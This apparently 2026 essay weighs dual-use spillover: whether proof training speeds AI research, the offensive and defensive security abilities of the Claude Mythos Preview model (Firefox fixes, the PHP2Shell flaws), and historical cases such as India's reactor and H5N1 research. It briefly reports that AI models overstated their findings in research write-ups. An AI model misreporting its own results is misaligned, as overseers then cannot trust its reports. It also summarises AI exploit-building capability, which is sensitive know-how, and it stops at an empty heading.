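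*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) reanalyzes the scores and fits them quite well with a jump when Anthropic moved to its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, which is still a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that a jump alone might explain the public models' scores, but not those of the unreleased models that METR included.

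If AI did double the pace, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Let efficiency grow at rate *m* and compute at rate *k*, so that capability grows at *m* + *k*. Doubling this without faster growth in compute requires a new rate for efficiency:

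new *m* = 2(*m* + *k*) − *k* = 2*m* + *k*

If *k* is between *m*/2 and *m*, efficiency must grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × computing). With computing fixed, increasing that rate two to three times takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because researchers have already used up some of the easier ideas.

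The same arithmetic suggests that a small gain in research skill would have a much smaller effect on overall progress. Suppose training in proofs made AI researchers' labour 10% more productive. The researchers would then discover better methods about 5% faster (√1.1 ≈ 1.05). If efficiency and compute contributed equally to progress, overall progress would be about 2.4% faster, and a year's worth would arrive about nine days early. The effect would be larger if the gain compounded, with better AI improving the next round of research.

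It is unclear how far this might compound. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling driven mainly by labour rules out the strictest theories of computing bottlenecks, though bottlenecks could still appear later. Davidson also argues that some of the faster progress needed no extra research effort, because reinforcement learning had made AI easier to improve.

### What AI researchers hand over to AI

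OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported that its research staff used 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for every working day of human labour. Of the agents' tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that an AI classifier judged successful, over half had needed at least one human intervention. Planning what to research was still a minimal share of the agents' output.

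OpenAI's November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to serve models. The rise since March is large, but researchers choose which tasks to give agents, so the October tasks may have differed in kind from the March ones.

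The research group Epoch AI used InnovationEval to test whether an AI model can invent a new method. Owen and Bye (2026) summarise the test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* The model receives a machine-learning problem on which human researchers have recently made progress, in a paper the model has never seen. It can run experiments, and Epoch AI compares its best method with the human one. The first human method used for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

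GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite using thousands of dollars of computing. Their write-ups overstated their findings. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and Owen's full report, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), explains that they already knew of the human method. One research problem is a small sample, and these models had far less computing than OpenAI's 10,000 agents did for Navier–Stokes. Still, the result supports Kumar's claim that AI research lags behind mathematics.

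It is compatible with METR's estimate, because agents can save researchers a lot of time on programming and experiments while people supply the ideas. METR itself found that AI could not yet, without human help, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, makes a similar point in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). A model may write far more code than a person, but its users are still delayed wherever its judgement is weak.

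The evidence so far supports Kumar's second premise more than it supports the hope of a long safe period. Mathematics is ahead, but AI research has also sped up since May. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reach the same view in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, based on METR's tests of public models. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps building better AI, less than a year away. That would leave little time to turn easily produced proofs into safeguards.

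### Three explanations of joint progress

None of this shows that mathematics made AI better at AI research. METR asked whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but didn't ask which part of the AI's training had made it useful. AI could have improved at mathematics and research together for at least three reasons, which have very different implications for someone deciding whether to fund a better prover.

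| Explanation | What happened | Effect of extra training in proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Practice at mathematics made models better at AI research | Research skill also rises |
| Common cause | Better pretraining or more computing improved both skills | Research skill hardly changes |
| Same recipe | Companies applied similar reinforcement learning to each skill separately | Research skill hardly changes, unless the project improves the recipe |

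More than one can be true at once. Causation can also run backwards, since faster AI research produces models that are better at mathematics.

The best evidence for a common cause is OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. The usual measure is log-perplexity, also called loss. For a text of *N* tokens, it is:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σᵢ log *p*ᵢ

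Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the losses of 13 models on code from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Reinforcement learning on proofs could not have directly caused this, because loss was measured before that stage. Better pretraining may therefore have helped OpenAI's models with both mathematics and research tasks over the same months.

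However, the commenter gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, the sudden fall is poor evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. It would still be evidence for a common cause, since better pretraining helps a model whether humans or AI invented it.

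A bigger difficulty is that two broad capability indices show no break in trend to match the fall in loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. If so, better pretraining does not automatically bring an equal improvement in mathematics or research.

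Longer reasoning may itself be a common cause of progress in mathematics and AI research. In the interview with Patel, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says that models do better on basically any reasoning benchmark when they think for longer. A company could therefore improve its results in both by paying for more computing when it uses a model, without further training.

The best evidence for the "same recipe" explanation comes from 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of AI progress sped up around when reasoning models appeared. These measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A common cause such as better pretraining should have helped those tasks too, whereas reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards would favour tasks that a program can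 grade. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic got the same boost later than OpenAI, that also suggests the cause was a training method that companies adopted at different times.

But these findings cannot separate the effect of the recipe from the effect of transfer. Companies trained reasoning models on mathematics and programming during the same period, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether training on one helped with the other. Controlled experiments on small models show that mathematics training can improve programming, which makes some transfer into AI research likely. InnovationEval counts against very strong transfer, since models that are excellent at mathematics did poorly at inventing a training method. It does not rule out a smaller effect, because Epoch AI could not compare these models with versions that lacked the mathematics training.

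OpenAI's uneven results across research tasks are weaker evidence than they look, because writing code to serve models may simply be harder than monitoring a training run. To identify the causes, we would need to know which tasks improved most after a particular kind of training.

I can't rule out that transfer plays some role, but the other two explanations probably account for more of the joint progress. They explain the timing of the 2024 and 2026 accelerations without assuming that mathematics gives models skills that InnovationEval did not detect.

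That is only partly reassuring, because researchers had to develop the recipe first. By Patel's account, they initially debugged reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming. That early work on mathematics advanced AI research, even if no skill ever transferred from one subject to the other inside a model. Funding a new way of training provers might do the same, but paying to run an existing method on more theorems probably would not.

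### An experiment that could separate them

A company could estimate all three effects by training copies of the same models differently. It would make three copies each of an older and a newer pretrained model, and give all six the same amount of reinforcement learning, mostly on an ordinary mixture of tasks. One copy of each model would do a fifth of its training on proofs, another would do that fifth on AI research tasks, and the third, the control, would do it on neither. The company would then test every copy on the same unfamiliar research problems, with the same thinking time and experiment budget.

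The results might look like this, with invented scores out of 100:

| Pretrained model | Control | Proof training | Research training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 20 | 23 | 35 |
| Newer | 32 | 35 | 47 |

In this example, better pretraining adds 12 points, research training adds 15 and proof training adds only 3. Most of the joint progress would then come from pretraining, the common cause, and from applying the recipe directly to research. If proof training added 12 points instead, funders of theorem provers would have much more reason to worry about speeding up AI research.

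Even a three-point gain from proof training might matter. Success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks rose by 23 points in seven months, or a little over three points a month. If scores on the new test normally rise at a similar rate, that gain would put the model's research skill about a month ahead. If the training also brought a useful prover forward by four months, the spillover ratio would be about 0.25, provided that this company's model determines when automated AI research arrives.

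A fourth copy could practise logic puzzles instead of proofs. If it improved as much at research, the benefit would come from any practice with checkable answers, and avoiding only theorem proving would achieve little. The company should train several copies under each condition, because a difference of three points could easily be chance. It would also need new research problems each time, since newer models had already learned about the method in Epoch AI's first test.

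Testing Kumar's claim that theory helps safety more than capabilities would require a different experiment, because the claim depends on what people do with proofs. One could recruit researchers in both areas, give a random half of each group a powerful prover, and have independent judges assess everyone's progress after six months. The judges could assess the capabilities work fairly easily by training a model with the new method and seeing whether it was better. The safety work would be much harder to assess, because a new safeguard may seem to work until it is tried on a model capable of defeating it.

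## Can skill at defending software be separated from skill at attacking it?

Software security is much closer than theorem proving to most of the dangers people fear, because attackers and defenders often search the same code for the same mistakes. The best-documented case of this overlap is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic initially gave it only to selected organisations because it was far better than earlier models at breaking into software.

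### Four tasks, and who needs them

Attacking and defending software involve four main tasks: finding a flaw, building an exploit (a working attack that uses the flaw), writing a fix and getting the fix installed.

| Task | Attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Need enough flaws to get in | Want to find every serious flaw |
| Building an exploit | Need it | Can often manage without, but it shows which flaws matter |
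| Writing a fix | Don't need it | Need it |
| Getting the fix installed | Don't need it | Need it |

Attackers and defenders need the same skill to find flaws in software. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how the company's engineers essentially told the model that a certain part of the Firefox browser's code contained a bug, and asked it to find the bug and build a test case that demonstrated it. An attacker could give the same instruction.

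False alarms are more of a problem for defenders than for attackers, because defenders have to investigate each one. PHP is a programming language used by some 70% of websites. Between July and mid-October 2026, its security team published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

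Attackers and defenders differ most in their need to build exploits. Mozilla generally doesn't build one to decide whether a flaw is serious. If a flaw causes certain kinds of memory error, Mozilla assumes that somebody could exploit it with enough effort, and fixes it. This saves time and avoids dismissing a flaw that later turns out to be dangerous. A developer could therefore try to train a model that is good at finding and fixing flaws but poor at exploiting them.

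An AI model that could find bugs but not build exploits for them would probably be worse at finding bugs. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes Mythos's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at building exploits, since a working exploit proves that the flaw is real.

Attackers do not need to write fixes. A good fix closes the flaw without breaking anything else, so its author must know what the rest of the program relies on, and sometimes what other people's programs rely on. Some of that knowledge would help an attacker, but much of it would not.

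A published fix helps attackers because it points to a flaw that still exists on systems that haven't installed the fix. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos could turn a published fix into a working exploit without human help. This used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks.

Installing a fix takes different skills again. A hospital has to find which of its machines run the program, test the new version and choose a time when doctors can manage without the system. Better tools for this work would help an attacker very little.

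Spillover is most likely when funding goes to finding flaws and least likely when it goes to installing fixes. The likelihood is harder to judge for writing fixes, because some of the skill required has other uses.

### How good was Mythos at each task?

The clearest improvement was in building exploits. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic tested models on flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in the part of Firefox that runs the programs in web pages. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, built a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos did so 181 times.

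Anthropic's results on two academic benchmarks, described in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), support the same conclusion. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the component of Google's Chrome that runs web programs. Every model in the comparison could trigger the flaws. Mythos used 21 of them to take full control of V8, while no other model did so with any of them in the standard setup. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws in widely used software, Mythos succeeded with 157 and Opus 4.6 with 15. The testers had switched off some standard protections for ExploitGym, so those rates would be lower in practice.

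Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in index scores since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Most serious attacks also require intruders to move from one machine to another after they get in. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test of this on a simulated company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to carry it out. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level security puzzles. No model had solved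 any puzzles at that level before April 2025.

In the institute's first tests, Mythos got stuck on another simulated network, which included industrial equipment. Epoch AI notes that the version Anthropic gave its partners has since completed that network too, again in three of ten attempts. Neither network had defenders watching it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company.

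It is much less clear that Mythos was a big advance at finding flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations, which were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search had also risen sharply. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for its partners, included up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos. With the same money, people might have found many of these flaws using earlier models.

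The case of curl, a library that programs use to transfer data, supports this. Its maintainers had already searched the code with several AI tools. Mythos found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Curl is one of the most heavily audited libraries, though, so there may have been little left to find. Software that nobody has searched carefully would be a better test of how much Mythos adds.

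We know even less about how well models repair code. Only one benchmark in Epoch AI's index explicitly concerns defence, and it tests whether a model can write rules for detecting intruders, not whether it can fix vulnerabilities. So we have an estimate, in months, of how far Mythos advanced attack skills, but we lack the comparable estimate for defensive skills that we would need to calculate a spillover ratio.

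### Was the attack skill a by-product?

Anthropic says it did not set out to make Mythos a good hacker. According to Carlini and colleagues, the model's security skills came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and the same improvements made it better at both fixing flaws and exploiting them.

A rival hypothesis is that Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train Mythos directly on security tasks. Mythos improved more at security than at most other things, and sudden improvements in a single skill often come from targeted training. Attacks are also nearly ideal for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a vast amount of public software is available to practise on and checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one. Anthropic had already built similar practice environments for programming.

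This contradicts Anthropic's own statement, which deserves a lot of weight because Anthropic, unlike outsiders, knows how it trained the model. The uneven improvement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a moderate general improvement in programming could look like a sudden leap in hacking. Suppose that an exploit takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and that better programming raises the chance of success at each step from 80% to 95%. The chance of completing all 20 then rises from about 1% (0.8²⁰) to about 36% (0.95²⁰). The ExploitBench results fit this explanation, since every model could trigger the flaws but only Mythos could regularly complete the exploits.

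Still, Anthropic says only that it did not "explicitly" train the model to have these skills. Ordinary programming practice might have included repairing many security flaws, which could teach a model a lot about exploits. Both explanations could be partly right. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward, so a model must already be a strong programmer before it can learn much from practising attacks.

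If skill at attacking software is a by-product of learning to program, developers cannot train a model to program very well without also making it capable of attacks. Leaving security tasks out of training would then delay the danger very little, and funders could support a bug finder without hastening it much. Most of the danger would come from ordinary commercial work on programming, which few people think of as security work.

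If direct training was responsible, developers could reward a model for finding and repairing flaws but not for exploiting them, and accept more false alarms. A foundation would then have to be much more careful about publishing attack exercises, even ones meant only for testing, because companies could train on them. Anthropic has already published the tasks and scoring software for one such benchmark, SCONE-bench, which measures how well models exploit programs that hold cryptocurrency.

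Under this hypothesis, competitors could also easily undermine one company's restraint, because they need suitable practice tasks more than they need a model as large as Mythos.

AI models' defensive skill has exceeded their offensive skill before, at least briefly. A month before Anthropic announced Mythos, it described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 could do much of a defender's work but little of an attacker's. Mythos then closed most of that gap. This fits either explanation, but if Anthropic's is correct, the only way to keep a model much better at defense is to stop improving its programming ability.

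Anthropic could settle the question by training one copy of the model without security tasks and checking whether it became nearly as good at building exploits as a copy trained with them.

### Mozilla's gains

Mozilla used Mythos to find security bugs in Firefox. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from typically 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mythos had found 271 of these, which Mozilla fixed in a single release, Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that normal use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them.

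The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs it had seen. That makes the fixes more valuable, because a government or well-funded criminal group might have found the same bugs without AI.

Firefox has several layers of protection, and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get through them. Nobody knows how many of these flaws attackers would have found or managed to combine, so Mozilla did not necessarily prevent 180 serious attacks.

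Some of Mozilla's best protection came from an earlier design change. Researchers had reported several ways to escape the sandbox that Firefox uses to contain untrusted web pages, all of which relied on the same design weakness. Mozilla changed the design instead of fixing each flaw separately. When its engineers read the records of the AI's searches, they saw many attempts at this kind of escape, all of which the change had blocked. Such a redesign requires some knowledge of how attacks work, but the result is almost useless to an attacker.

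Mozilla also had advantages that most defenders lack. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and Firefox can update itself on most users' computers. Across all the software Anthropic had searched by April, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the possible flaws. One reason was that people checked the most serious reports by hand before Anthropic sent them, to avoid overwhelming maintainers.

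### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP's maintainers had far fewer people. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors who give no verdict on a report until one of them has read it and tried to reproduce the problem. In October 2026 they released fixes for two critical flaws, known together as PHP2Shell. Under the right conditions, either could let an attacker run programs on someone else's web server.

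A human PHP developer had noticed the first signs of one of these flaws in 2024 while fixing something else. The team suspected an attack might be possible but could not find a concrete way to carry one out. Every repair they considered had drawbacks, such as breaking existing websites or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The work stalled and restarted for months, which the PHP Foundation now calls a "structural failure".

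AI-assisted researchers ended the delay by showing how dangerous the flaw was. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. Everyone at the foundation who worked on security made fixing it their top priority. The foundation had scanned PHP with Mythos earlier in the year, but it credits Calif, OpenAI and another firm, Wiz, with revealing the flaw's full impact.

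So this flaw got fixed because someone built an exploit, the task that defenders seemed least to need. PHP might have acted sooner if it had followed Mozilla's rule of assuming that serious memory errors are exploitable. But Mozilla can follow that rule because it has enough engineers to fix almost everything. A small team has to decide which problems can wait, and knowing which ones an attacker could use helps a great deal. Keeping exploit skills out of a bug finder would therefore do the most harm to the most understaffed defenders.

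PHP released the fixes on 21 October, 71 days after the reports. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October. According to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026), a few highly skilled attackers had either stolen details of the flaws or found them independently.

In *PHP2Shell*, Constantin (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the problem before attackers did. The dates support this, since the August reports came 67 days before the first observed exploitation attempts, but careful attackers might have used the flaws earlier without anyone noticing.

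The flaws' identification numbers began circulating online on 20 October, two days before the planned release. There had been millions of attack attempts by 22 October, according to *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026). Few seem to have worked. *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes "limited success" among criminals, and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found the same later that month.

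Corvin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China attacked targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and broke into a network with ties to the US government.

Whittaker thinks that coordination prevented much worse harm. The maintainers had arranged to give the largest web-hosting companies the fixes before the public release, and the information mostly stayed secret. This shortened the deployment lag for a large share of the world's websites. Whittaker also thinks defenders were lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. At the end of October, Whittaker warned that many servers were still unpatched.

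In early December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. We can't tell from the lack of mass break-ins alone, because we would expect it both if the flaws were less dangerous than people feared and if the early fixes worked.

On balance, I think defenders gained from the research on PHP. They learned that a flaw they had left open for two years was dangerous, and most large hosts could repair it before most criminals knew how to use it. The attackers who broke into the 24 firewalls may also have benefited, but nobody has shown that they learned of the flaws from the researchers' work.

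### Can defenders use AI as freely as attackers?

Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that AI favours attackers even when both sides have the same models. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports the argument, which Chismon published in September:

1. An attacker's work is mostly technical and has a clear measure of success, because an exploit either works or doesn't. Automated systems do well with such signals.
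2. Defensive work often has no clear sign of success.
3. An attack may simply fail, but defenders act on the live systems they are trying to protect. A bad fix or firewall rule can cause the very disruption they wanted to prevent.
4. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which limits how much defenders can automate.

Suppose, for example, that an AI agent changes a hospital's firewall. If nothing happens afterward, the network may be secure, or an intruder may be inside undetected. If the change cuts doctors off from their patients' records, the hospital has done itself as much harm as many attackers could. An attacker whose agent fails at one hospital, by contrast, can try another.

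The argument is strongest for people who run networks. It applies much less to people who write software, because they can work on a test copy and break it as often as they like. A crash produced by Mozilla's system is as clear a signal to Mozilla as it would be to an attacker. The fix is harder to judge, since passing every test doesn't guarantee that nothing else has broken, and PHP still has a person work on every patch. But maintainers can take the time to do this before release, without putting a live system, such as a hospital's, at risk.

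Failed attempts can hurt attackers too. A spy who sets off an alarm may lose access that took months to gain, and may reveal a flaw that defenders then fix. Criminals who attack thousands of websites at once care less about these consequences. The AI Security Institute's simulated networks didn't include them, so its results don't show how well Mythos would do at an attack that had to stay secret.

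Chismon recommends that defenders start with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarising threat information for human analysts. His agency worked with the AI Security Institute on guidance about more ambitious uses. The institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* says AI could bring "game-changing improvements" and lists making systems harder to attack and detecting threats among the possibilities. The two positions are compatible if defenders need more time than attackers to learn how to use AI safely, so that attackers benefit first.

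Carlini and colleagues similarly expect defenders to gain more in the long run, when developers can use AI to fix bugs before they release code, but they think attackers could have the advantage at first.

### Have attacks increased?

Martin reports that software makers issued fixes at record rates in the months after June 2026, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks by 22 September. This is encouraging for defenders, although many users may not have installed the fixes yet, and some of the most serious break-ins are discovered only months later.

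The October attacks on PHP don't overturn that finding. Criminals routinely rush to try any widely publicised flaw, and the millions of attempts had limited success. The compromised firewalls show that attackers gained something, but they are too few to show that attacks in general have risen as much as fixes have.

Most attackers may also not be limited by a lack of software flaws to exploit. Over the summer, models from several AI companies got into real systems during security tests. Martin notes that in most cases they used basic means, such as exposed passwords or other credentials. If criminals can already get in that way, better access to exploits may not increase the number of attacks very much, and fixing hundreds of browser bugs may not reduce it much either.

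The calm may also partly reflect who had the strongest models. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic expected models as capable as Mythos to become widely available within 6 to 12 months, or between November 2026 and May 2027. Martin's report came before that period, so the lack of a rise by September is only weak evidence about what will happen once most attackers can use such models.

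## What do earlier dual-use technologies show?

Nobody can yet say who will gain most from models like Mythos, but some older technologies have been in use long enough to judge who gained from them. The seven in this table all began with a protective or peaceful aim, and each also helped people do harm or could have.

| Technology | Original aim | Channel of spillover | Did anyone foresee it? | Who gained? |
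|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian reactor in India | Peaceful nuclear research | Plutonium in the used fuel | Yes, years before the test | India's weapons programme |
| Gain-of-function research on influenza | Early warning of pandemics | Published knowledge and laboratory accidents | Yes, before publication | Disputed |
| Drug-discovery model | Safer medicines | Predictions of toxicity | Not until a conference raised it | Drug developers, and no known attacker |
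| Fuzz testing | Reliable software | The same tools find flaws for attackers | Yes, from the start | Probably defenders |
| Public-key cryptography | Private communication | Criminals encrypt other people's files | Yes | Mostly defenders |
| Penetration-testing tools | Testing one's own defences | Criminals use the same tools | Yes | Disputed |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | AI that does what people want | More attractive products and more investment | Partly | AI companies and their users, with the effect on safety disputed |

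### Nuclear aid and India's 1974 test

In 1955 Canada agreed to provide India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States agreed to supply its heavy water. According to *Exporting Disaster*, a history on an anti-nuclear campaign site, Canada paid $9.5 million of the roughly $17 million cost as foreign aid. The reactor started up in 1960 and, according to the Nuclear Museum, produced most of the plutonium for India's first nuclear test, in May 1974.

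The spillover was physical, because running a reactor turns some of the uranium in its fuel into plutonium, and India had a plant at the same site that could extract it. The only barrier to using the plutonium in a bomb was India's promise to Canada, quoted by Abraham and Ramana, to use the reactor and its products "for peaceful purposes only". India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion, but they point out that setting one off is technically no different from setting off a weapon. Dawn reports that Joseph Cirincione, a campaigner against nuclear proliferation, believes India broke its promise and now admits it was testing a weapon design.

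Canadian and American officials foresaw this. According to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*, data from the reactor alarmed Canadian inspectors in 1968, who thought India could make up to 12 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year. In 1970 the United States told India that a test would break their agreement, and Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, later gave a similar warning. A State Department cable from the day of the test, Schneider's *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), says that Canada's nuclear regulator had thought in 1972 that India could easily divert enough material for a bomb and pass it off as scrap or processing losses.

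These warnings had little effect, partly because India was a low priority for President Nixon. A declassified intelligence estimate from August 1972, included in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), put the odds that India had decided to test at "roughly even". A review after the test concluded that the evidence had supported odds of 60–40. A Japanese diplomat had correctly named the desert where the test took place, but American officials discounted his report because it was not his ministry's official view. When Canada cut off fuel and equipment after the test, the Soviet Union supplied them.

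The effect of the aid is harder to estimate. India wanted to be independent and had chosen to make its own fuel for CIRUS, so it might have built a similar reactor without help. The first such reactor it designed itself, Dhruva, started up in 1985, which suggests that Canada brought the test forward by about a decade. But Dhruva's designers had learned from CIRUS and might have needed longer without it. Alternatively, a government without CIRUS might have pushed them to finish sooner.

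### Influenza research

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists call this gain-of-function research because it gives a virus a new ability. The teams wanted to know whether bird flu could cause a human pandemic. They also hoped health agencies could use the results to recognise dangerous strains early and prepare vaccines.

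A hostile group might learn from the published papers, and an accident could release an altered virus. Because of the first danger, an American advisory board asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to leave out important details. Influenza researchers paused the work in January 2012. The board changed its mind after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in full that year. The US government stopped funding some research of this kind in 2014, resumed in 2017 with stricter review, and announced another pause in 2025.

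The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani argued in 2014 that the defensive value was small. Health agencies examined too few animal viruses, too late, for a list of worrying mutations to give much warning, and the same mutation can have different effects in different strains. They also estimated the risk of an accident. At high-security American laboratories, they put the chance that a worker would catch an infection at 0.2% per laboratory per year. For ten laboratories over ten years, the chance of at least one infection is then:

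1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Most such infections would not start a pandemic, but one that did could kill millions of people.

Supporters of the H5N1 experiments answer that the work settled an important question, since some scientists had doubted that the virus could spread through the air between mammals. Health agencies also consider known mutations when they decide which strains to prepare for, though no H5N1 pandemic has yet tested the warnings these mutations provide. How much warning they give depends on how quickly somebody collects and examines a new virus, so a country with poor surveillance gains little from the research but still shares the risk of an accident.

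### A drug-discovery model and toxic molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used machine learning to look for new medicines and predict which molecules would be toxic, so that chemists could avoid them. Its researchers considered misuse only after a Swiss government laboratory invited them to a security conference, as Hendrix (2022) recounts in *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*.

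In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi (2022) describe redirecting a drug-discovery model towards toxic molecules to see what would happen. They report that it proposed about 40,000 candidates in less than six hours. Some were known chemical weapons, and the model rated others as more toxic than VX, one of the most poisonous nerve agents. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called the paper a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to find drugs.

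The two skills overlapped almost completely, because a prediction of toxicity is equally useful to someone avoiding poisons and someone seeking them. But the extra danger may have been small. Urbina told Chemistry World that some of the predictions were bound to be wrong, and nobody made the molecules to check. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, objects that the world already has plenty of chemical weapons without AI. An attacker also needs ingredients, equipment and a way to release the poison, and a longer list of candidates provides none of these. If those needs determine when an attack becomes possible, the spillover ratio can be close to zero even though the skills are nearly identical.

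### Fuzz testing

In 1988, Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was working over a telephone line during a storm when electrical noise added stray characters to his commands and crashed several programs. He then had his students send random characters to standard Unix programs. They crashed or froze between a quarter and a third of the programs on each version of Unix they tried. Miller's aim was to improve reliability, but he and his students also saw the security risk. One of the bugs they found came from the same careless programming practice that had let the Morris worm, an early piece of self-spreading software, into many computers that year.

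Attackers took up fuzz testing too, but defenders then gained an advantage by doing it on a scale few attackers could match. Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to test open-source software continuously and for free. After five months, it was trying 10 trillion inputs a day on 47 projects and had found over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential security vulnerabilities (Chang, Arya and colleagues, *OSS-Fuzz*, 2017). By May 2025, the service had helped maintainers find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities across 1,000 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* project page.

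OSS-Fuzz reports flaws privately to maintainers, which usually gives them time to fix the flaws before attackers learn of them. Maintainers can also test each new version before releasing it, which prevents some flaws from reaching a hospital.

As with Mozilla's repairs to Firefox, nobody knows how many attacks these fixes prevented. In 2024, Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities* reported that Google had used AI-assisted fuzzing to find a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that most secure websites use. The flaw had been there for about two decades and had escaped years of fuzzing. Kilian and Ingram (2026) acknowledge in *From Finding to Fixing* that OSS-Fuzz's success also adds to maintainers' work, and they describe Google's efforts to have AI write the repairs.

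### Public-key cryptography

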